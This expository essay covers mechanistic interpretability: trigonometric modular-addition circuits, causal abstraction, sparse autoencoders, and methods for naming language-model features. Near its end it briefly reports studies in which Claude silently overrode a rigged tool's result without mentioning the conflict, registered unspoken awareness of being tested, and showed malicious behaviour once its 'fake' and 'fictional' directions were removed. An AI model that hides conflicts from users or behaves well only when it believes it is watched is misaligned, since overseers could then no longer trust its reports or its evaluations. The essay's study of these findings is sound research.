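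Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

For *c* = 1, *a* + *b* − *c* is 7, which is a full turn, so the score is 1. For *c* = 2 it is 6, one step short of a full turn, and the score is 0.62. The right answer wins, but with 113 numbers on the circle its neighbours would score 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies gives it a clearer lead:

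| Frequency *k* | Score for *c* = 1 | Score for *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| Total | 3.00 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. A wrong answer may come close at one frequency, but it does badly at others.

### Removing and keeping frequencies

The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million in all. A sum of five cosine terms, one for each frequency, accounts for 95 per cent of their variation. A good fit doesn't show that the network works this way, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its loss. This penalty is close to zero when the network gives the right answer nearly all the probability, and would be about 4.7 if the network guessed evenly among the 113 answers.

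| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only ten directions of neuron activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. The network's first step contains a sixth frequency that later steps hardly use. A probe could read that frequency, but finding it would reveal little about how the network adds.

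The improvements in the table show that the formulas can do the addition but don't describe the network exactly. The network also does some computation that isn't trigonometry, and it adds slightly better when that computation is removed.

Using only the five frequencies, the team could also measure the trigonometric mechanism developing between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. This development was not visible in the network's answers, and its performance on new pairs improved suddenly only afterward.

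Someone can also use the account to build an adder. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a simple two-layer network can add without training if a person sets its weights to suitable cosines. The probability that it gives the right answer approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

### Whose angles are they?

The observer uses sines, cosines and circles to describe multiplications and additions that take place in the network. Nobody gave the network angles, and it outputs the answer with the highest score whether or not anyone thinks of its numbers as angles. Unlike "the neuron signals the north corner", this explanation has no step that requires an interpreter.

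Some of the details do depend on the observer. If we rename every symbol *n* as 14*n* modulo 113, every sum the network gets right is still right, but frequency 14 becomes frequency 1. The number 14 therefore comes from how we name the symbols, much as "north" came from outside the ring of head-direction cells. The network uses five circles under either set of names.

The circles also appear in other networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies of modular addition that found them, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar trigonometry in a network that answers with pictures of numbers. But the task is convenient for an observer who knows trigonometry. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work of Nanda's team to other operations, notes that Fourier transforms, the standard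 way of splitting a pattern into frequencies, are specific to modular addition.

### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks that both use circles may still add in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. One had ordinary attention, which helps a transformer multiply by letting it vary how much weight it gives to each part of its input. This network added angles as described above, a method the team calls the clock.

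The other network had constant attention, so it always gave both numbers equal weight. It also placed the numbers on circles, but then found their midpoint, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the narrow slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The team calls this method the pizza because of those slices. This method needs absolute values instead of multiplication, and an ordinary layer of neurons can calculate those easily.

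The pizza's score for an answer is the clock's score multiplied by a number that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

These are the scores for three sums that equal 1 modulo 7, again with *k* = 1:

| Sum | Clock, *c* = 1 | Clock, *c* = 2 | Pizza, *c* = 1 | Pizza, *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
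| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Both methods choose 1 every time, but the pizza method's margin for 1 over the other answers shrinks as the two numbers being added get further apart on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both have their midpoint at the centre, so the pizza method can't tell the pairs apart using a single circle. The network partly makes up for this by using several circles.

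When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have accepted it at 75 per cent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that each formula explains 81 per cent of the variation in artificial scores generated with the other, and concluded that explained variance alone can't distinguish the two methods.

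When all but three circles were removed, the clock network still got every sum right and the pizza network got 91 per cent right. This test isn't decisive either, because it shows that both networks use circles but doesn't show how they combine the numbers. The pattern of scores is better evidence. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between *a* and *b* in the pizza network, as the formula predicts, but not in the clock network.

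### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether even a single network has a unique explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to calculate XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A machine could do this by checking for "either, but not both". It could also check for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

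The network was small enough for the team to examine every part of it. They found 85 sub-networks that calculated XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The team then worked in reverse, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network where interventions had the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in total. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, though it fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once.

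Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, and that the ideal version of this explanation is unique. They think researchers should look for explanations of the network itself that describe real causes inside it and that evidence could refute. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer. The clock and pizza algorithms can give the same answers, so only explanatory faithfulness can distinguish them.

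That standard should exclude some of the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, because a sub-network that works alone may contribute little when the rest of the network is present. But the 159 matches had already passed a causal test, so there may be a single ideal explanation that researchers can't identify.

A network doesn't need an interpreter just because it has several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. A planet moves in the same way whichever one they choose. But if a neuron's activity fits "AND" and "OR" equally well, calling it an AND gate reflects the observer's choice rather than a distinction within the network. The trigonometric account is less open to this problem, because any rival would have to explain why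 removing ten particular directions ruins the network's addition.

### When the map does the adding

The causal test in the XOR study comes from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 7, and we suspect that it adds the first two to get an intermediate sum *s*, then adds the third. Given 3, 5 and 2, this algorithm computes *s* = 1 and answers 3. Given 1, 3 and 0, it computes *s* = 4 and answers 4. We run the network on both inputs, then copy the part of its state that we think holds *s* from the second run into the first. If we are right, the network should now answer 4 + 2 = 6, which neither original run gave. Researchers repeat this with many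 pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted answer.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first use an alignment map to turn the network's state into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for *s*. After the swap, they reverse the map to turn the numbers back into a network state. In most studies the map is linear, and in practice it only rotates the state, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

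*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the same task. The proof needs a few assumptions, chiefly that different inputs always produce different states in each layer and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it.

The three-number network shows informally why this happens. There are only 343 possible inputs, and each produces a different network state, so a complicated enough map can work like a table that lists the value of *s* for each input. When we swap in *s* = 4, the reversed map has to supply a network state, and it can supply any unused state that the later layers turn into 6. The network then outputs 6, as predicted, even if it never adds the first two numbers separately. The map identifies the input, finds *s*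 and selects a state that produces the required answer, so the observer who built the map is acting as the homunculus.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps in practice. One task was to work out who receives something in a short story. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is "Juana". With a non-linear map, the right algorithm matched language models with random weights almost perfectly, though such models can't do the task. In another task, certain variables seemed easy to find in the first layers of a network but not in the third when the maps were linear. That difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

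One safeguard is to test a map on new material. A map failed when the test stories contained different names from the training stories. Keeping maps linear also helps, and in the largest language model the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes did better than the model. The non-linear probe for black and white discs in Othello-GPT posed a milder version of the same problem.

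Nanda's team explains the network fairly well without acting as its homunculus. The team maps the neurons to the trigonometry using ten fixed directions, which are too few to hold a table of 12,769 answers, and could leave them unchanged while the network added.

### Is "Monday" part of the theory?

Suppose someone uses a network that adds modulo 7 to work out days of the week, with 0 as Sunday. Given 3 and 5, it outputs 1, and the user learns that five days after Wednesday is Monday. The network would do the same computation for someone using it to work out where a dial with seven positions will stop.

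In *How to think about mental content* (2013), the philosopher Frances Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. Here, the mathematical function, addition modulo 7, belongs to the theory of how the system works. "Monday" is what she calls a gloss, which scientists add for their own purposes. In *Explaining representation*, a reply to a critic, she says one purpose is to show that the theory has answered the everyday question it started from, such as how the machine gets the day right. Egan thinks the physical states that carry content are real, but in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* she says they have meaning, and can be accurate or inaccurate, only relative to a gloss. The answer 2 would be a mistake about the day only for someone who took the numbers to be days.

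In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Andrew Richmond asks how talk of representation helps scientists, setting aside what representation is. He answers that such talk lets them use the structure of one subject as a model of another. Someone who finds a computer on a beach might call its electrical pulses 1s and 0s and its circuits AND gates, and these names suggest hypotheses about which part affects which. Similarly, researchers use the motions of the Sun and Moon to model the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator. Richmond thinks they can do this without settling whether the gears really represent the Moon. The word "rotation" seems to have helped Nanda's team in the same way, by suggesting which products to look for.

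Realists about content object that both views leave out part of what needs explaining. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* defends the explanatory role of content against Egan. In *Representationalism Defended*, Mohan Matthen welcomes her distinction but argues that the relation between the two kinds of content shows how a perceiver is connected to its surroundings. We might predict when a frog will snap from a mathematical function that maps patterns of light to tongue movements, but the function wouldn't explain why snapping keeps the frog fed. Realists can raise the same objection to Richmond, because a model helps a scientist only if something in the system corresponds to it. If the system succeeds because of that correspondence, it seems odd to treat "representation" as just a helpful way of talking.

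The realists are right that success depends on the world as well as the mechanism. But we can explain this success without deciding what the internal states are about, as we could with the frog's bug detector. The objection is also stronger for frogs than for this network. A frog that snaps at the wrong things starves, however scientists interpret its brain, whereas 2 is the wrong answer to 3 + 5 only because people chose to train the network on addition modulo 7.

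Oron Shagrir raises a different problem in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. If scientists need everyday content to identify which function a system computes, and that content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Renaming the days shows how this could happen. If Sunday is 1 instead of 0, the same network, with the same weights, receives 4 and 6 and outputs 2, so it now computes *a* + *b* − 1. *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues more generally that mathematical content fails requirements that philosophers place on any theory of content, including that the content be determinate. The function therefore also depends partly on the observer, although the network's operations on its internal numbers are the same under every naming.

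### The sum without the angles

We can replace "the angle for *a* + *b*" with "state K" without losing anything from the causal account. Two input symbols produce K through a series of multiplications and additions, the output weights turn K into 113 scores, and one symbol gets the highest score. We need to mention addition to explain why that symbol is correct, but addition here is a fact about the task, and nobody has to read it from K.

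Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so researchers could check the label "adds modulo 113" on all of them. The label "adds" would be wrong, since the network outputs 37 for 100 + 50. "Adds angles" fits this network after training, but not during its first thousand passes through the data, when it was memorising pairs. It doesn't fit the pizza network at all.

Removing any of the five frequencies makes the network's answers worse, so its output depends on them. The output barely responds to the sixth, although an observer can find that frequency in the network just as easily.

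## Language-model features named by people and by other models

Nanda's team knew what its small network was trained to do and could use trigonometry to describe how it worked. A large language model produces text about almost anything, so nobody can list in advance the distinctions it might represent. One popular approach is to find candidate distinctions with an algorithm that needs no labels, and name them afterwards.

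### Splitting an activation into features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. A single number in the list is hard to interpret because it often rises in response to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than there are numbers in the list. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few features are active at once.

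Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how a sparse autoencoder tries to recover those features. It approximates an activation **x** by a sum of learned directions **d**, each multiplied by a strength *z* that is zero or positive:

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ.

In the standard version, training adjusts the directions, and the weights that calculate the strengths, to minimise

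(error in rebuilding **x**)² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The number *λ* sets the size of the penalty for using features. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions rebuild the activation exactly, and so does a strength of 5 on the third alone. The strengths add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so the penalty is smaller for the single feature.

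For Gemma-2-2B, a fairly small language model, Korznikov's team split lists of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. The analysis uses no labels and has the same limitation as the ring of head-direction cells, which had no mark for north. It produces a numbered list of directions, and somebody still has to identify what each one represents.

### From top examples to a name

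*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for naming a feature. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and pick out the passages where the feature is most active. A person, or more often another language model, reads these passages and writes a phrase that fits them.

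Researchers score the phrase in several ways. In simulation, a language model uses the phrase to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and researchers compare its predictions with the real activity. In detection, the language model picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, researchers mark tokens in passages, and the language model predicts which marks are on tokens that activate the feature.

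*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), includes a feature that researchers have named "ends in 91". Suppose the feature's top passages include these invented examples: "in 1991", "a total of 491" and "£3.91". "Ends in 91" is an obvious name. A fuzzing test might then mark "291" in one passage and "1919" in another, and the name would pass if the feature was active only on "291".

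But this test could miss that the feature can also be active before the model answers. The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculating tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The feature was already active while Claude was processing the problem. "The answer will end in 91" would be a better name in this case, but someone who had seen only the top passages would have had no reason to choose it.

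The remaining test is whether the feature affects anything. The team used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result, but "ends in 91" contributed more to the answer. A more direct test would be to switch off "ends in 91" and see whether Claude then answered 492.

### Do the names fit?

The passages that most activate a neuron or feature depend on which text the researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, and often saw a clear pattern. When they took the sentences from a different collection, the same neuron seemed to stand for something else. Each collection covers only a small part of English. The problem also affected directions that combined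 several neurons, so moving from neurons to features doesn't automatically solve it.

Looking only at a neuron's strongest responses also hides its weaker ones. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter standard, that a neuron named for a concept should be active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. A neuron named "years" would fail if it were inactive on the year "1987" or active on "flight 1987". They also tested whether the neuron carried the concept's influence on the output, a kind of claim that causal abstraction makes precise. They applied both tests to names that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. Even the names with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their names implied.

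These were single neurons, and researchers adopted sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons are hard to name. Heap and colleagues therefore tested the names of autoencoder features. They took the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable weights, and replaced those weights with random ones. They trained autoencoders on the resulting models, which can't produce a sensible sentence, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a large language model name and score them.

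The scores were often close to those for the trained models, especially for the larger Pythias. As a control, the team gave each token a new random input every time it appeared. Control scores were near chance, so the scoring does detect when there is no pattern.

The names for the random networks may well have been accurate. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so one of its features can be active on "the" and little else, and "the word *the*" is then a correct name. The name describes a regularity in the text that the network preserves but has not learned to use. The fit of the names didn't reveal a difference that Heap and colleagues found between random and trained networks. Features of random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas the later layers of trained networks had features that responded to a wider range.

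Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and crippled the autoencoder instead. In one baseline the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another they could move, but only within a fixed angle of those values. The team compared such baselines with fully trained autoencoders:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
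| Fit of the names | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising because it comes from an intervention test. It suggests that researchers can edit a model's output using features that are not the model's own units.

The "partly random" features had room to learn something. The fixed angle let their directions turn about 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. A direction that turns that far towards a target at right angles to it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison is still evidence against taking a high score as proof that a name describes one of the model's own distinctions.

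### Whole sentences instead of names

A phrase such as "ends in 91" conveys little, and researchers have begun to train language models to describe activations at greater length. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that take in another model's activations and answer whatever a researcher asks about them in ordinary language. The researcher might ask which language a text is in, or whether the other model is aware that someone is testing it.

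An oracle can answer such a question without getting the answer from the activation, because the question itself suggests a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10 per cent, and one oracle made up an irrelevant story about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and that their stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether they are right.

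Activation oracles can also miss concepts that a model represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models trained on a guessing game to use a secret word internally without disclosing it. An oracle trained on such a model's activations could develop a blind spot for particular concepts, although one might have expected it to specialize in them. So an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

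Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to avoid leading questions altogether. Their "natural language autoencoder" consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and nobody labels the activations.

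Without some preparation, the verbalizer produced nonsense. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each, and first trained both models on these guesses. After this warm start, the rebuilt activations accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the originals, and after full training for 60 to 80 per cent. The main stage of training uses no labels, but the warm start builds in a fluent reader's ideas about what matters in a text.

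Some of the descriptions pick out states that the model uses. When Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit several times. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. About half the time, Claude's second line changed to fit the edit, for example to "a ferocious mouse". In another experiment, the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed something that Claude's choice of number depends on. The couplet result is weaker evidence, because adding anything to do with mice might make the word "mouse" more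 likely.

Other descriptions are wrong. When the team checked claims about the text Claude had just processed, 64 per cent of those about its general theme were correct, compared with 28 per cent of those about particular people or things and 24 per cent of those about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports these figures and describes a follow-up experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

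The experimenters asked Claude to make its initial guesses false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After full training, the autoencoder that started from false guesses explained 68 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for one that started normally. Yet 99.3 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims were implausible. Most of the normal autoencoder's claims were implausible too, and the plausible share fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during training.

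One explanation is that a few correct details help a lot. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when it made up everything else, and a version trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers that word, still reached 67 per cent. Another explanation is that the false statements followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But a consistent falsehood would pass the same check. If "Portuguese fishing villages" reliably accompanied Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn the connection, and the phrase would work just as well in French. A person also reads the description,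 but accurate rebuilding shows only that the reconstructor could use it.

Larger models may do better. Claude's descriptions were plausible much more often than Qwen's, even though they produced less accurate reconstructions. This is also a reason not to judge descriptions by reconstruction accuracy.

### Naming a state by what it makes the model say

All these methods get their words from a reader outside the model, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gets them from the model's own output. Its "Jacobian lens" estimates how a slight change in an activation would affect the model's later words.

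For each layer, the team calculates how a small change in the activation **h** alters the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a table of numbers, **J**. The model already has a table **W** that converts its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens is

scores = **W** **J** **h**.

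A direction is named "rugby" because, on average, moving the activation in that direction makes the model more likely to produce "rugby" now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to produce the word from the word's role in a particular prompt.

In one experiment, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the team replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, Claude answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, the swapped-in word was among the model's five most likely outputs in 88 per cent of trials.

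This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the team chose these directions for their effect on words and expected something like it. In a more informative version, the team obtained a separate representation of each concept by asking Claude to "Tell me about" it and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split this representation into a part that a few lens directions could account for and a remainder. The lens part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5 per cent. This effect disappeared when the team also stopped the remainder from reactivating the lens directions in later layers.

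Most of what looks like the model's representation of rugby has almost no effect on whether the model outputs "rugby". This part may matter for something else, but it is most of what a researcher would see by comparing activations for different sports.

The lens also picks up states that the model isn't about to put into words. The team told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting, and "orange" appeared in the lens halfway through "crookedly". When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Anthropic adds in its summary of the work that once "France" is active, the model can use it to supply the capital, the currency or the continent, which means that many parts of the model use the same state. Blocking these directions left Claude able to converse normally but impaired its more complex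 reasoning.

The words still come from a fixed list. The basic lens has names only for concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. Usually no more than 25 lens directions were strongly active at once, and together they never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in an activation. If the model draws a distinction that has no token, the lens shows the nearest available words or nothing.

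### Does the network share our concepts?

There may be many such distinctions. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) criticises the common argument that because people use certain concepts to perform a task, a network that performs it must have learned the same concepts. A network could tell sweaters from shoes by their overall shape, by shoelaces, by a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or by the backgrounds in its training photographs.

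People can be wrong about what a network is detecting. One image classifier labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon when noise too faint for people to see is added, so the classifier must be using something that people don't. Researchers often interpret a unit in an image network by generating a picture that activates it strongly. Freiesleben points out that they are looking for familiar things in an ambiguous image and tend to find them.

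He sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part must eliminate or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. The evidence he reviews for single units is weak on both counts. In one well-known study of image networks, a unit counted as matching a concept if the regions it responded to overlapped by as little as 4 per cent with the regions people had marked, and the best examples reached only about 30 per cent. One network had up to 37 units for "airplane". Removing units that supposedly stood for parts of a class reduced accuracy on that class by only about 8 per cent on average.

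Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, suggest a reason to expect a mismatch between human concepts and those a network learns. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, and image classifiers aren't trained to communicate. This argument is much weaker for language models, which are trained to continue human communication. Freiesleben also expects generative networks to represent concepts better than classifiers do. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but don't keep them in single units. That is compatible with a lens direction for "rugby", which is spread over many units and has the right kind of effect.

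Another question is whether researchers find these structures in a network or make them. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, takes this question from the philosophy of science, where structural realists hold that science discovers structures that exist in nature, and structural idealists hold that people impose them on experience because they are useful. Culcu classified five papers on neural networks and judged three to be idealist and none realist, but one person's classification of five papers is weak evidence about the field. Culcu also notes that if networks do discover real patterns, networks of different designs should arrive at similar ones.

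Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover known features from artificial activations. They built the activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another recovered only 3 of the 3,200, yet explained about two-thirds of the variation in the same data using a different set of features. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, the best type recovered 43 per cent and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

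So even when there is a structure to find, a method can produce a different one that describes the data reasonably well. For a real language model, nobody has a list like the 3,200 to check the result against.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that interpretability is a communication problem between people and machines whose concepts differ. They propose inventing words for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but still precise.

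Researchers added a new token to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers for that token, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. This shows that a model can respond reliably to a word nobody has used before. But the researchers already knew what length and variety were. It is harder to turn a distinction found only in the model into one that a person can use.

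Schut and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing only against itself. They looked for directions in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept only the directions that another version of the network could learn from example positions and that appeared in AlphaZero's games but seemingly not in human games.

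Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, next saw AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first.

Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A major strength of the study is that nobody had to look at a direction in the network and name it, so people were less tempted to see something familiar in it. The grandmasters learned from examples and were tested on their moves. They may still have learned something slightly different that happens to lead to the same moves, just as a decoder trained on faces and cars may have learned about roundness.

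### From the feature to the answer

The explanation of Claude's arithmetic still works without the name "ends in 91". We can say that state K is active while the model processes the problem, a rival state is active on the tool's result, and K contributes more to the output "491". An explanation such as "Claude realised that this was a test, so it behaved well" is harder to restate this way. Fraser-Taliente's verbalizer produced remarks about testing in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for 10 of the 16 evaluations examined, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test. If we replace these remarks with a meaningless label, we know only that the label is more common in tests than in ordinary use. Gurnee and colleagues supply part of the missing link to behaviour. Directions for "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active during such tests, and removing them could bring out malicious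 behaviour that had not appeared before.

Names based on a feature's top examples often fail on other texts, because those examples come from one collection and show the feature only at its most active. The verbalizer's descriptions are more reliable on themes than on details, so "the text concerns Korean history" is a safer label than the name of a particular king. The label "rugby" in the sports experiment is better supported, but the lens defines it as a tendency to produce that word, so it might not cover everything the model does with the sport, particularly any processing that never affects the model's choice of words.

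Swapping the lens directions changes the model's answer, so later layers respond to them. Later layers also respond to some of what the verbalizer describes, as shown with the rabbit and the mouse. For most of the tens of thousands of features in an autoencoder, nobody has checked whether later layers respond to them. A fitting name doesn't show that they do, because features in a network with random weights can also have fitting names.
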